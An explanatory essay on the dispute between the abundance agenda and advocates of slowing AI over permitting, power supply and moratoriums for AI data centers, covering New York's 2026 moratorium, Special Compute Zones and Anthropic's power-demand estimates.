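# The Abundance Agenda and AI Slowdown: The Dispute over Building Data Centers and Power Quickly

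## What the abundance agenda and AI slowdown mean, and how a data center gets approved

The abundance agenda aims to remove the legal and administrative barriers that keep the United States from building more housing, energy, infrastructure and technology. "AI slowdown" is a looser term for proposals to delay frontier AI (the most capable models at a given time) so that law, safety research or public debate has time to catch up. Both bear on data centers, the warehouses full of specialized chips where companies build and run large AI models. The biggest draw as much electricity as a city, and both they and their power supply need government approval. Some advocates of abundance, and some people who worry about the dangers of AI, want quick approvals so that frontier AI stays in democracies. Others who fear AI think slow approvals are worth keeping because they slow AI development. Many residents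 also oppose data centers over noise, water or electricity bills.

On July 14, 2026, New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed Executive Order No. 62, which halted state environmental permits for new data centers able to use 50 megawatts or more. It was the country's first statewide data center moratorium, a temporary legal halt to approving or building new ones, and the two sides of the dispute judge it in opposite ways. Fifty megawatts would supply more than 45,000 homes, according to WXXI News' *Gov. Hochul once resisted a data center pause* (2026). One project the order probably stops is a 500-megawatt data center that Stream Data Centers wants to build in a technology park in rural Genesee County, according to WAMC's *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium* (2026).

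*New York’s Data Center Moratorium is a Huge Mistake*, published in the conservative magazine City Journal, argued that the order meant New York had chosen to "opt out of the race" for computing capacity, probably to the benefit of Texas, Georgia and Virginia. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont welcomed the order, saying that an idea once called radical was becoming a reality, according to Axios' *New York offers Democrats a roadmap for data center fight* (2026). Many New York legislators thought Hochul had done too little. They had already passed a bill that applies to data centers of at least 20 megawatts and requires them to produce their own energy, some of it renewable. *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far* (Dalban, 2026) reported that upstate residents and environmental advocates were still pressing the governor to sign it in early December.

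### Where the abundance agenda came from

Derek Thompson, a writer at *The Atlantic*, coined the phrase "abundance agenda" in January 2022. WBUR's *Is abundance the answer to America's problems?* (2022) quoted him calling it a "simple plan to solve all of America's problems." The plan was to increase the supply of essential goods and services through more spending, building and education. Thompson later said he was prompted by pandemic shortages, first of masks, then of tests, vaccines, cars and baby formula. He complained that American leaders were venting about problems instead of inventing solutions.

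The ideas were older. YIMBY activists ("yes in my backyard") had spent years campaigning against zoning rules that block apartments. In 2019 the economist Tyler Cowen and Patrick Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe, called for a new field, "progress studies", to find out why technology and living standards improve and how to speed that up. Thompson and the *New York Times* columnist Ezra Klein drew on both strands in their book *Abundance*, published in March 2025. They argued that much American scarcity is "chosen", because well-meant rules, piled up over decades, stop liberal cities and states from building what their voters say they want. Thompson said in Publishers Weekly's *A Path Forward for Liberals* that he first had medical supplies, housing and energy in mind, and that work on the book extended the idea to science and technology in general.

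Supporters of the abundance agenda want fewer points at which someone can stop a project. They call for zoning that allows denser housing, shorter environmental reviews, quicker approval of power plants and transmission lines, and public agencies able to carry out large works themselves. Several think tanks turn these aims into bills, including the Institute for Progress, the Abundance Institute, the Breakthrough Institute and the Niskanen Center, which in June 2024 published a plan for building an "abundance faction" in American politics. A producer of the movement's annual conference, which began in 2024, wrote in Breakthrough Journal (2026) that state legislatures had passed hundreds of housing and energy permitting bills in two years. He added that the movement could fail by breaking up into its separate causes while the public turns against data centers, solar farms, new housing and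 aluminum smelters.

The abundance movement included AI early on. *The Abundance Gang Has a Big AI Problem*, a hostile article in The New Republic, reports that Inclusive Abundance, which acts as the movement's organizing arm, counts AI among five core policy areas. The article also observes that towns now fight data centers chiefly through community meetings, air quality standards and public-interest lawsuits, all of which abundance writers regularly complain about as obstacles.

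Economists call such obstacles friction. Schrager, in *Expect More Data Center Moratoriums*, defines friction as anything that may slow, divert or stop economic activity, and she notes that people who fear AI might find New York's pause reassuring for that reason. Legal friction comes from permits, reviews, lawsuits, hearings and local vetoes, and it can slow AI even when nobody intends it to.

### What slowing AI means, and why it leads to land and power

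A government that wanted to slow AI could regulate models, by capping the size of the largest development projects or requiring tests before a company releases a product. It could also limit who may buy chips, or restrict the construction of data centers. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from Sanders's Senate office, takes the last approach. It describes a bill that would halt new AI data centers nationwide to slow the development of AI and "give democracy a chance to catch up." The reasoning is that fewer data centers mean less compute (the computing capacity, mainly specialized chips, on which companies develop and run AI), and less compute means slower gains in what AI can do. Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy* disputes this reasoning, arguing that the inputs of a data center (land, electricity, cooling, fiber and chips) are mostly easy to find elsewhere.

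Compute is used for training and inference, which make different demands on land and power. Training builds a model, with thousands of chips working on a single calculation for weeks or months. Inference runs the finished model for users, for as long as the model is in use. In ChinaTalk's interview *Energy*, Ben Della Rocca, who led work on AI infrastructure at President Biden's National Security Council, said that the compute behind frontier models was growing four to five times a year, a rate that would multiply it by 16 to 25 in two years. More efficient chips offset part of the increase, but Della Rocca still expected a single frontier training run to need gigawatts within a few years. One gigawatt is twenty times New York's threshold and, at the ratio WXXI News gives, enough for about 900,000 homes. He thought inference would instead need a network of possibly smaller data centers spread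 around the country.

A limit written in megawatts does not separate AI training from inference. Hochul's order applies to sites that can use 50 megawatts or more, whether for training or inference. Foley's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists exemptions for data centers used mainly for manufacturing, medical care or education. The federal bill covers facilities for developing AI models at scale and facilities for operating them, according to Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026), so it would apply to the servers that run an AI office assistant as well as the site that trains the next model.

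A delay of a year or two seems so important to some people in this dispute because they expect takeoff soon. Takeoff is the period in which AI speeds up its own improvement and, later, the growth of industry. If AI systems take over much of AI research, they will do it as finished models, so their research will run on inference compute. A country's whole stock of chips and power would then help set the pace of its takeoff, and a data center that opened too late would not contribute to the early stage. Someone who expects no takeoff, or expects it decades from now, has much less reason to care whether a data center in Genesee County opens in 2028 or 2030.

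### The approvals, step by step

Permitting covers all the approvals a project needs before construction or operation. A developer usually pursues several at once, so the slowest one determines the opening date.

A data center first needs local approval for its site. The county or town decides whether its zoning code allows a data center there. If it does not, the developer asks for a rezoning or a special permit, which normally requires public hearings and a vote by an elected board. Residents may hear of a project late, because companies often ask officials to sign nondisclosure agreements. In Memphis, where Elon Musk's company xAI built a very large data center, more than a dozen local officials signed them, and some City Council members knew nothing of the plans, according to The New Republic. No national deadline applies to local approval, and a local moratorium can block it altogether.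 Brookings counted at least 100 localities that had approved a moratorium by late July 2026.

States issue most of the air and water permits that data centers need. Backup diesel generators can require air permits, as can the gas turbines that some data centers run every day. Under the federal Clean Air Act, state agencies issue most air permits and have one year from a complete application to decide on a large new source of pollution. Cooling systems may also need permits to withdraw and discharge water. According to The New Republic, xAI began operating in Memphis without going through the permitting process, possibly illegally. The NAACP has sued the company.

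Some states add their own environmental review, and New York's order uses that review. According to ECOS's *New York Governor Issues First Statewide Moratorium on Large Scale Data Centers*, the Department of Environmental Conservation is withholding its discretionary permits while the Department of Public Service prepares a single study of the environmental effects of data centers as a class. Governor Hochul has spoken of a pause of about a year, but the law firm Foley found no fixed deadline in the order. Another firm, Phillips Lytle (2026), told its clients to expect uncertainty from the omission. Developers who need to borrow billions have to plan for a pause with no set end date.

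The project then needs a grid connection. Interconnection is the approval and physical work that connect a large power user or power plant to the grid. The utility or grid operator studies whether existing lines, substations and plants can carry the new load, then decides what new equipment the connection requires and how much of it the applicant must fund. In May 2026, nearly 12 gigawatts of data center load were in the New York grid operator's queue, and more than 8 of those had arrived in 2025, according to the order's figures in DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026). Many of these requests may never lead to a data center, because a developer can ask for power in several places and build in one.

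The best-known wait times are for power plants, which have their own queues to connect to the grid. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that a typical plant finished in 2023 took almost five years to go from connection request to commercial operation, compared with less than two years for one finished in 2008. A data center's wait can be much shorter if the local grid has spare capacity. If it doesn't, the data center may depend on new plants and have to wait for them.

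A developer can avoid part of this by generating power on site. The New Republic reports that more than three-quarters of the on-site capacity now coming online at data centers burns natural gas. But Arnab Datta, a director at the Institute for Progress, said in the ChinaTalk interview that gas turbines had already sold out, and that the manufacturer GE Vernova thought the shortage could last past 2030. A developer who installs on-site turbines must also return to the state for a larger air permit.

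Transmission lines take the longest. A line that crosses several states needs a route, landowners' agreement or the legal power to build without it, and usually the consent of each state's regulators. Construction of SunZia, a line that carries wind power from New Mexico toward Arizona and California, began about 17 years after it was first proposed. That is an extreme case, but it shows why data center companies prefer sites next to existing lines and power plants.

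Federal environmental review applies only when a federal agency has a decision to make. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), in force since 1970, requires an agency to study the environmental effects before it leases land, grants a permit or provides money, but does not require it to choose the least harmful option. Small or routine actions can qualify for a categorical exclusion and skip detailed study. Others get an environmental assessment, and those with significant effects get a full environmental impact statement. Impact statements finished between 2010 and 2018 took four and a half years on average, according to the White House Council on Environmental Quality. In 2023, Congress set limits of two years for a statement and one year for an assessment, which agencies may extend. Opponents can still sue over a study they consider inadequate. A data center on private land with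 no wetlands to fill and no federal money may not need NEPA review.

A company that builds on a Department of Energy or Department of Defense site avoids many state and local land-use rules, as Della Rocca explained, but the lease is a federal decision and so is subject to NEPA. President Biden's January 2025 order on AI infrastructure, which Della Rocca helped write, relied on such sites. President Trump replaced it that July with an order that also offers federal land.

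The federal government's control over the rest is uneven. It has almost no say in ordinary zoning. It writes the main air and water statutes, but the states mostly apply them. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission regulates interstate transmission and wholesale power, while states regulate the utilities' service to their customers. In June 2026 the commission issued an order to show cause, which required New York's grid operator and transmission owners to justify their rules or change them. The Defense Production Act lets the President give priority to chosen contracts for turbines and transformers. Export rules determine which countries may buy the best American chips. A president can therefore do a lot to speed up federal sites and the supply of some equipment, but much less about a county board that rejects a project.

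### Who stands where

The people who want the fastest construction come from both parties. Della Rocca served a Democratic president, and the Trump administration has pushed permitting reform. The Institute for Progress proposes Special Compute Zones, where very large AI clusters would get quick federal approval in return for strong security. Conservatives at City Journal want the growth and blame New York for its power shortage.

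Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez lead the opposing side in Congress with their proposed national moratorium, and Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House energy committee, has also called for a national halt. Local opponents are a much larger and more mixed group. Brookings describes hundreds of groups in cities, suburbs and farm country that complain mostly about bills, water and the environment, and less often about AI itself. Some Republicans are on their side, including Governor Greg Abbott of Texas, who has called for a ban on new AI data centers in rural neighborhoods.

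Others take a middle position and would allow construction on conditions. Hochul wants data centers to bring their own power or pay a premium for it, and her administration suggests $1 million in local benefits for every megawatt, or $500 million for a project the size of the one in Genesee County. Tech:NYC, a trade group whose members include Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, said in July that a twelve-month pause was far too long. By October it preferred Hochul's approach to the legislature's bill.

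People who fear AI can still disagree about data centers. *Sanders's Data Center Moratorium Is Risky Strategy for AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, shares the senator's worries but doubts that a temporary building halt would slow AI much. Supporters of abundance can disagree too, and some organizers would rather leave AI out of the movement.

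## The case for fast permits and power for AI in the United States

Each new generation of frontier models has taken far more electricity to train than the last, which few people on either side dispute. Supporters of fast construction argue that the United States has plenty of energy but approves and connects new supply too slowly. They say that companies unable to build their clusters (large groups of chips wired together to work on one job) in the United States will build them elsewhere, and that the host country can protect the models from theft and set the rules for them. The case for federal haste is much weaker if any one of these claims is wrong.

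Two documents make most of the case. The Institute for Progress' *Compute in America* (2024) is a three-part series. Its third part, by Tim Fist and Arnab Datta, came out in early 2025 and contains the policy proposals. *Build AI in America* (2025) is a report by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Anthropic would use a good share of the power it asks for, which is a reason to check its numbers.

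### From rising power demand to an American site

Growth in compute has increased the power a single training run needs, even as chips have improved. OpenAI trained GPT-4, released in 2023, on 25,000 chips that drew about 30 megawatts, according to reports that the Institute for Progress cites. Microsoft and OpenAI were reportedly planning a supercomputer for as early as 2028 that would need up to 5 gigawatts, about 167 times as much.

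Electricity is still a small part of what an AI data center costs. The Institute for Progress calculates this for Nvidia's H100 chip. A data center full of them costs about $45,000 per chip to build, or $11,250 a year over a four-year life. Each chip draws 700 watts at peak. If it runs at 80 percent of peak and cooling and other equipment add a quarter, the average is again 700 watts, which costs $552 a year at nine cents per kilowatt-hour, or about 5 percent of the yearly capital cost. On these numbers, a chip that sits idle for one month wastes about $940, more than its electricity bill for a whole year. Companies building these data centers therefore care much more about when power arrives, and whether it runs around the clock, than about its price.

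The claim that approvals, not a lack of energy, hold the country back rests on American energy resources and the record of building. Natural gas already produces more than 40 percent of American electricity, and the Institute thinks geothermal heat in the West has even greater potential. Fist's *Establishing Special Compute Zones*, a short version of the proposal, reports that more than 70 percent of energy projects waiting for a grid connection withdraw because of the long waits. It also reports that the country builds about 500 miles of new transmission lines a year, down from 4,000 in 2013. Anthropic counts only high-voltage lines and finds a steeper fall, from an average of 1,700 miles a year in 2010–2014 to 55 miles in 2023.

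Equipment shortages also delay projects, and faster environmental reviews would not fix them. Turbines are scarce, and Fist puts the wait for a large transformer at one to two years. He concedes that markets would solve many of these shortages given enough time, so his case for federal action depends on how soon one thinks the country needs the power.

Training clusters can go almost anywhere with electricity because they don't have to answer users quickly. The Gulf states offer cheap fuel and sovereign wealth funds that will pay construction costs up front, and in 2025 the Institute for Progress reported that American companies were looking there. It also listed reasons to build in the United States. The country has the best data center engineers, theft is harder there, and a foreign site might lose access to American chips if Washington tightened its export rules. These advantages make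 companies' threat to leave less believable, and the Institute acknowledged that nobody could tell how much of the announced investment would go abroad.

The last step in the case is the argument for keeping frontier AI in democracies. Its supporters say that training comes before every use of a model, so the country with the best training clusters has outsized influence over AI in general. American intelligence agencies can help protect a model kept in the United States, and the government can oversee its development. Fist adds that the United States could withhold its best models from adversaries if AI turns out to be as useful for hacking, espionage and weapons design as its developers expect. Anthropic considers leadership at the frontier vital for "democratic countries' military advantages". It wants a democratic country to show that it can also build quickly, without copying China's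 way of building, in which local officials often skirt environmental reviews to meet targets from above.

People worried about AI risk had heard a version of this argument for years: if the people who care about safety slow AI down, they will mostly slow it in the United States, and less careful people elsewhere will take the lead. *Let's think about slowing down AI*, a 2022 AI Impacts essay by Katja Grace, restated the argument to dispute it.

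*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, an August 2026 guest post by Fist, Khan and colleagues on the economics blog Noahpinion, discusses Kimi K3, which it calls the best Chinese model. It cites a White House claim that Moonshot AI trained the model on top-end Nvidia chips accessed through cloud services in Thailand. The post also complains that American rules let Chinese companies legally rent advanced chips through the cloud, so the problem lies in the rules at least as much as in the chips being abroad.

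The argument for keeping frontier AI in democracies does not by itself justify building in the United States, because a cluster in Japan or Norway would also meet that goal. The case for an American site specifically has to rest on American security agencies, American jobs, and distrust of Gulf monarchies as hosts.

### Ten years for one power line

In *Compute in America*, a talk that shares its title with the series, Datta (2025) argued that officials take years over a permit because they expect a lawsuit and try to make every study lawsuit-proof. Developers cannot tell how long this will take, and investors demand higher returns because of the uncertainty.

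His example is Cardinal-Hickory Creek, a 345-kilovolt line between northeast Iowa and south-central Wisconsin. Its public regulatory process began in 2014. Local governments and three federal agencies gave their first approvals in 2019 and 2020, and the builders finished in 2024 after years of litigation. The line, which used no new technology, connected nearly 200 emissions-free energy projects to the grid.

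Defenders of Wildlife and other groups sued over the stretch of the Cardinal-Hickory Creek transmission line that crosses a national wildlife refuge, and in January 2022 a federal court blocked construction there, according to Public News Service (2022). One set of appeals ended in July 2023. Federal permitting finished that October, according to the government's Permitting Dashboard (*Cardinal-Hickory Creek 345 kV Transmission Line Project*, 2017). In March 2024 a judge again halted work on a crucial segment, and an appeals court in Chicago then overturned the injunction, according to Power Technology. The government did not win the case over the agencies' review until September 2025, after the builders had finished.

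This supports Datta, but less clearly than his summary suggests. Five or six of the ten years passed before the agencies had approved anything that opponents could challenge. His explanation covers those years only if officials spent them guarding against lawsuits, and the dates alone don't show whether they did. The opponents feared a precedent for development in other refuges and were not merely stalling. The owners replied that the new line would replace existing ones there and take up less of the refuge. When Judge William Conley ruled for the government in 2025, he wrote that he was "sympathetic" to the claim that the utilities and agencies had found a loophole in refuge law, according to Bloomberg Law's *Agencies’ Cardinal-Hickory Creek Transmission Line Review Upheld* (2025). A faster process would have brought clean power to the grid sooner but left less time to argue about the loophole.

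Cardinal-Hickory is also unusual. The Niskanen Center found that only 3.5 percent of transmission projects in the 2010s went through the strictest federal environmental review, and it considers federal permitting a secondary or tertiary concern for many lines. But those projects accounted for 26 percent of the new miles, and the long lines that could carry gigawatts to a remote training site are more likely to resemble Cardinal-Hickory than the average project.

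Some transmission lines stall for reasons that permit reform would not address. The Mid-Atlantic Resiliency Link is a planned 100-mile, $960 million line. PJM, the region's grid operator, approved it in 2022 and spread the cost across all its customers. Consumer advocates in several states now ask why their residents should pay for a line that would supply data centers in northern Virginia, according to Latitude Media.

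### How Special Compute Zones would work

The Institute for Progress designed Special Compute Zones for clusters of at least 5 gigawatts each, about 50 times the size of the largest cluster in early 2025. The Institute hopes for tens to hundreds of gigawatts in all, and wants the President to appoint an "AI data center czar" to run the effort. Fist favors concentrating on a few places because fewer parties have to agree and because companies and the government can share the cost of power lines and plants.

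The zones would go where building is easiest, on federal land with little local control, at existing nuclear sites, in areas with good geothermal or solar resources, and at coal plants about to close. Seventy-four coal plants totaling 35 gigawatts will retire by the end of 2029. The average plant on that list is smaller than half a gigawatt and would cover less than a tenth of one cluster's demand, so these sites are attractive mainly for their existing transmission lines. The Energy Department's Loan Programs Office can lend money to convert them to other power sources, including natural gas.

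The Institute has two proposals on environmental review, one modest and one drastic. The modest one would let the Energy Department pay out federal loans earlier. The department cannot release loan money until environmental review ends, which for a new reactor in practice means waiting for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. A company planning a small reactor might have to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on design and licensing before it received any of the loan. The Institute wants a categorical exclusion for work that barely disturbs the land, such as design, site studies and buying materials, so that the department can release money in stages. The laws on water pollution and nuclear safety would still apply.

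The drastic proposal relies on the Defense Production Act. One part of the act lets the President make loans "without regard to the limitations of existing law". The Institute thinks this might allow agencies to waive environmental review for the most urgent data centers and even to override state and local zoning. It also suggests emergency procedures, a national security exemption from the Endangered Species Act, and classified reviews, which would leave opponents little to challenge in court. It admits that projects under the act have so far always gone through environmental review, and the court rulings it cites for a broad reading concern similar clauses in other laws. A zone that depended on this reading could therefore face, from the start, the kind of lawsuit the Institute wants to avoid.

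The Institute would also have the President use the act's priority powers to move data center orders to the front of the queue for gas turbines, transformers and switchgear, and for parts and materials such as the special steel in transformer cores. Data centers would wait less, but this would not by itself increase the number of turbines made, so some other customer, perhaps a utility that needs a plant to serve households, would wait longer.

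Federal loans matter in the plan because private investors are reluctant to fund a technology's first large plants. NuScale, the first company with an American-approved small reactor design, had a deal to sell a group of Utah utilities 26 percent of a planned plant's output at $59 per megawatt-hour. After material prices and interest rates rose, NuScale asked them to commit to 80 percent at $89. The utilities refused and the project ended. The problem with gas plants is that they take up to 20 years to pay for themselves, while the chips they power last about four, so an AI company might switch to a cheaper power source long before it has recovered the money. The Institute still expects gas to supply most of the power in the short run.

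For the longer run, the Institute favors geothermal power from deep drilling. A set of three wells can produce about 10 megawatts, so 5 gigawatts would take 1,500 wells. American drillers have drilled far more than that in each major shale region over five years, and the wells in five regions could in principle have supported more than 130 gigawatts. This calculation covers little besides drilling capacity. The Fervo Energy pilot that the Institute cites produced 3.5 megawatts, and no such project had reached utility scale when the Institute made the calculation.

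Unlike ordinary permitting reform, the zones would require AI companies to have strong security. The Institute argues that these companies spend too little on security for a reason that no single company can fix. If a foreign government steals a powerful model, the whole country suffers, and the thief can run the model for far less than it cost to train. But a company that spends heavily on guarding its models falls behind rivals that do not. Economists call this a market failure, since each company acts sensibly and the public gets too little protection. The government could correct it by requiring strong security in return for quick access to power, which every AI company badly wants. Companies would then have to invest in security to get ahead.

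The requirements would cover networks, hardware, suppliers and staff. Companies would have to meet existing military and civilian security standards, which the Institute considers a useful baseline but not enough against the best state-backed hackers. Federal agencies would help by screening employees, tracking chip shipments and running test attacks on the data centers to find weak points.

The logic is sound, and the 5 percent figure for electricity explains why speed should be worth so much to the buyers. But the design has two limits. A company that can get power quickly another way can stay out of the zones and avoid the conditions. The conditions also cover only theft and sabotage, so a company could satisfy all of them and still train a model that behaves dangerously.

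### Anthropic's 50 gigawatts

Anthropic estimated in July 2025 that the American AI sector would need at least 50 gigawatts of electric capacity by 2028 to keep pace. It based this on forecasts for that year and on the United States' share of the power that data centers use worldwide, which is almost half. In 2023 Schneider Electric, which sells electrical equipment, expected AI data centers to need 14 to 19 gigawatts worldwide. In 2024 the research firm SemiAnalysis forecast about 80 gigawatts worldwide, with 56 in the United States. The think tank RAND later projected 117 gigawatts worldwide, and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory projected that American data centers of every kind would need 74 to 132 gigawatts, mostly for AI.

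Fifty gigawatts is near the bottom of what these sources imply. Half of RAND's figure is about 58 gigawatts. SemiAnalysis's 56 gigawatts leaves out cooling, and adding the 25 percent that the Institute for Progress allows for cooling would raise it to 70. But the world forecasts in the list rose at least sixfold within about two years, which gives little reason for confidence in any of them.

Anthropic also made a bottom-up estimate, starting with training. It expected a single frontier training run to need a 2-gigawatt data center in 2027 and a 5-gigawatt one in 2028. If a handful of American companies did the same, they would need 20 to 25 gigawatts for training. Anthropic noted that many experts expect inference to use about as much power as training or more, which brings the total to at least 40 to 50 gigawatts. The two methods roughly agree, but they are not fully independent. For the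 5-gigawatt figure, Anthropic cited leading AI developers, its own projections, and the second part of *Compute in America*, which in turn relied on reports of Microsoft's and OpenAI's plans.

The estimate is hard to prove wrong because it describes what the country would need to keep its place, not what companies will build. If the United States has 30 gigawatts of AI capacity in 2028, Anthropic could say that the country fell short, and its critics could say that the country never needed 50.

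Anthropic's figure for national demand cannot be tested until 2028, but its timetable can be checked now, in late 2026. Anthropic estimated that a frontier training site takes 18 to 24 months to build and needs nearly all its approvals before work starts, so a site meant for 2028 had to have them by 2026. It suggested that agencies choose federal sites by December 2025 and finish environmental reviews by June 2026. A company that breaks ground in October 2026 would open its site between April and October 2028 if nothing slips. Permitting reforms that Washington adopts from now on will therefore do little for 2028, and the case for them has to depend on their benefits in later years. The data center requests in New York's grid queue, many of them speculative, equal almost a quarter of Anthropic's national demand figure.

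Anthropic makes separate proposals for training and inference. For the few huge training sites, it proposes that the government lease Defense and Energy Department land in the West, next to public land suitable for solar and geothermal plants. Washington can speed up the federal review these sites require, and they avoid local zoning, which is outside its control. Agencies could study the typical effects of data centers once, before anyone picks a site, and reuse the work later.

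Anthropic would have the government use laws that let the Energy Department join a power line project as a partner and approve it in place of state regulators. It hopes to limit this to lines of several dozen miles within one state, and wants developers, not households, to pay. It would also like utilities to connect new power plants in two or three years instead of four to six. As a last resort, the President could use the Defense Production Act to order the connections, though Anthropic grants that this would be hard operationally and politically.

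For the smaller, scattered data centers used for inference, Anthropic suggests general measures, such as a single nationwide wetlands permit for data centers and one environmental review instead of two for geothermal projects. It also proposes federal stockpiles of transformers and more apprenticeships for electricians. Much of this would also help factories and housing developments, and these proposals are the company's closest to the ordinary abundance agenda.

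The Institute for Progress and Anthropic disagree about on-site power. The Institute considers power plants on the data center's own site the most viable way to reach 5 gigawatts quickly. Anthropic points out that even the largest American nuclear plants produce only 4 to 4.5 gigawatts, and thinks regulatory and physical limits make it difficult to build 5 gigawatts beside a single data center before 2029. If Anthropic is right, the big training sites will need the grid, and slow approvals for power lines and grid connections matter more than the Institute's plan allows for.

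### Speed without security terms

Anthropic presents American leadership in AI as a matter of national security, but it does not propose that AI companies meet any security standard in exchange for faster approval. Its cybersecurity proposals deal with foreign-made grid equipment, which might contain backdoors for hackers.

*Toward a New Developmentalist Politics*, the first newsletter issue from the American Compute Project, a small advocacy group, bases its case on economic growth. It cites a Harvard analysis that attributed the vast majority of American economic growth in the first half of 2025 to data center spending. It also cites Data Center Watch's count of $64 billion in planned data centers that opponents had blocked or delayed. The group's founder concedes that some of those projects may have been in the wrong place, but argues that "a million veto points" should not be able to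 stop projects that serve the public. Writing partly for conservatives, the founder worries that the right is turning against growth just as AI gives construction workers a share in a technology boom.

The growth figure covers a single half-year, and some of the money would have gone into other investments if companies had not spent it on data centers. The newsletter also hints that foreign adversaries welcome the opposition. Its evidence, that the dean of a Beijing institute for AI safety attended an event held by Senator Sanders, is very thin. The newsletter's main argument does not depend on this claim, and it has an advantage over the Institute's because a permit with no conditions is quicker to grant than one with many. That speed may be enough to persuade someone who sees AI as a useful industry like any other. The Institute would answer that a 5-gigawatt cluster is a poor investment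 for the country if China can steal what it produces.

### Whether each new gigawatt feeds the race

Someone who fears frontier AI can accept most of this and still object that new clusters make the danger arrive sooner. The Institute's own account of the market failure supports this objection. If companies neglect security because they are racing each other, then giving them all more electricity sooner lets them race faster, even if their data centers are better secured.

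Anthropic's 2025 report did not address this objection, though the company has since backed calls to manage the pace of AI development. The nearest thing to a reply comes from the Institute for Progress. In August 2026, after more than 1,300 employees of AI companies had signed an open letter on slowing the automation of AI research, Fist and Khan proposed that the government prepare thresholds for dangerous kinds of automated research. If AI crossed one, companies would get incentives to shift people and chips toward safety work and toward spreading existing AI through the economy. Fist and Khan think a ban on data centers would be a poor tool for this, since it would also take computing power away from medicine, business and defense against cyberattacks.

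Fist and colleagues argue that domestic capacity would give the United States time for such a policy. They estimate that American models are about eight months ahead of Chinese ones and that the lead could grow to more than two years. A longer lead would let the United States deal with dangerous research without falling behind, and would strengthen its hand in negotiations. They estimate that tighter export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment would add several months, and that stopping Chinese companies from training on the outputs of American models would add about seven more. Their list of ways to extend the lead also includes protecting models from theft and making data centers easier to build at home. The largest gains they state come from restricting China's access to chips, equipment and model outputs, so someone could support those measures and still oppose fast permits.

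A commenter on the first post asked how extending the lead fits with slowing down, since staying ahead seems to require advancing the same capabilities that its authors might want to restrain. A lead of eight months or two years improves safety only if American companies, or the government on their behalf, hold back when a threshold is reached. A company with a new 5-gigawatt cluster and billions of dollars in chips losing value every month has strong reasons not to. Fist and colleagues propose preparing the thresholds and the means of checking them in advance, though they are not certain that the benefits of pacing would outweigh the drawbacks.

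## The case for slow construction as a brake on AI

Many people who fear frontier AI doubt that a company with billions of dollars in chips will hold back when its models cross a danger threshold. Some of them would rather slow the company earlier, by making it wait for buildings and power. An engineer can copy algorithms and trained models in minutes, but a large data center takes about two years to build even after approval. It also usually needs the consent of a town or county board.

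### What a county can stop

A county board can refuse to rezone land for a data center, even though it can't tell OpenAI how to train a model. Microsoft gave up a planned 244-acre data center in Caledonia, Wisconsin, after 2,000 people in the area signed a petition against the rezoning, according to 404 Media's *An Incomplete List of Successful Anti-Data Center Legislation*. In Arizona, the developer Tract withdrew a $14 billion proposal after local authorities blocked it, according to International Business Times' *AI Data Center Backlash Grows as Philadelphia Protesters Demand Moratorium*. The same article cites Data Center Watch's count that opponents blocked or delayed 75 projects worth $130 billion in the first three months of 2026, roughly as many projects as in all of 2025.

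Campaigns against AI itself have had much less effect. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses PauseAI, an international group that wants to halt the training of the most powerful models. Its largest protest, in London in February 2026, drew about 300 people. Around the same time, a petition in a small Pennsylvania town collected over 1,800 signatures and stopped a data center project. Signing a petition takes less effort than going to a march, so the numbers overstate the gap in enthusiasm. But the petitioners, unlike the marchers, had a local target they could stop.

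Kelley, in *Globalize the Resistance to AI*, hopes to turn this resistance into a "people's off switch". He admits that the resistance has done little so far to stop AI's advance, and that companies have begun to move projects abroad, for example to India.

"Off switch" is also an overstatement, because blocking new data centers slows growth but leaves existing ones running. Slowing growth can still matter a great deal, because AI companies have been adding compute so fast. If a country's compute tripled every year, a complete stop to new capacity would leave companies, one year later, with a third of the compute they would otherwise have had. Refusing permits takes longer to have an effect, since the data centers that will open next year already have theirs.

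### Deliberate halts and accidental friction

The case for a brake includes both the claim that a government should deliberately halt construction to slow AI and the claim that the country should keep its existing delays, even though nobody designed them for AI. These claims need separate defenses.

A legislature that deliberately halts construction can choose which sites to include, set conditions for ending the halt, restrict chip exports at the same time and plan how to use the delay. Brookings argued in July 2026 that moratoriums work only if officials use them to gather data, improve transparency and get legislators, industry and residents to work together. A deliberate halt is politically vulnerable because it needs a majority to pass and one later vote can end it. *Sanders's Data Center Moratorium Is Risky Strategy for AI* predicted that Congress would repeal a moratorium even if it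 passed one, because AI companies and their investors have far more political leverage than Sanders.

Opponents can use existing law to slow construction without winning a new political majority. Counties, state agencies, utilities and courts each have some power to delay a project, and an AI company would have to defeat them one by one or persuade the federal government to override them all. Most people who use these powers are concerned with something other than AI. Gallup found in 2026 that 71 percent of Americans would oppose an AI data center in their area, compared with 53 percent for a nuclear power plant. The reasons they gave most often were environmental harm and the lack of community consent, according to ZNetwork's *The data center fight is going global*.

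These motives make friction an imprecise way to slow AI. A county board is most likely to reject the project whose neighbors are best organized. It may block a data center for online banking while a far more dangerous training cluster goes ahead on federal land. The rules also delay things that most people who fear AI want built, such as apartments and the wind projects that waited for the Cardinal-Hickory Creek line. Anyone who wants to keep all the friction to slow AI has to think the slowdown is worth these losses.

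A person can accept either claim without the other. An abundance supporter could vote for a one-year national halt with clear conditions and still want to shorten every environmental review afterwards. Someone who distrusts national bans might still oppose a bill that gives AI data centers a special fast lane. Permitting reform could also speed up housing and power lines while leaving out large data centers. This would keep most of the brake on AI with less delay to other construction, though some of the brake would be lost because new power lines also carry electricity to data centers.

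### Friction during a takeoff

Construction delays would matter more late in an AI takeoff, when AI systems direct robots and human workers in the factories that make chips, turbines and more robots. Factories would then help build more factories, so growth would depend on how long each round of construction takes.

A fixed legal delay slows growth more when construction is faster. Suppose an industry needs five years to double its capacity and permits add one year to each doubling. Over ten years the industry grows fourfold without the permits and a little more than threefold with them. Now suppose AI and robots cut the building time to one year, while the permits still take a year. Over ten years the industry then doubles ten times without permits, growing about a thousandfold, but only five times with them, growing 32-fold.

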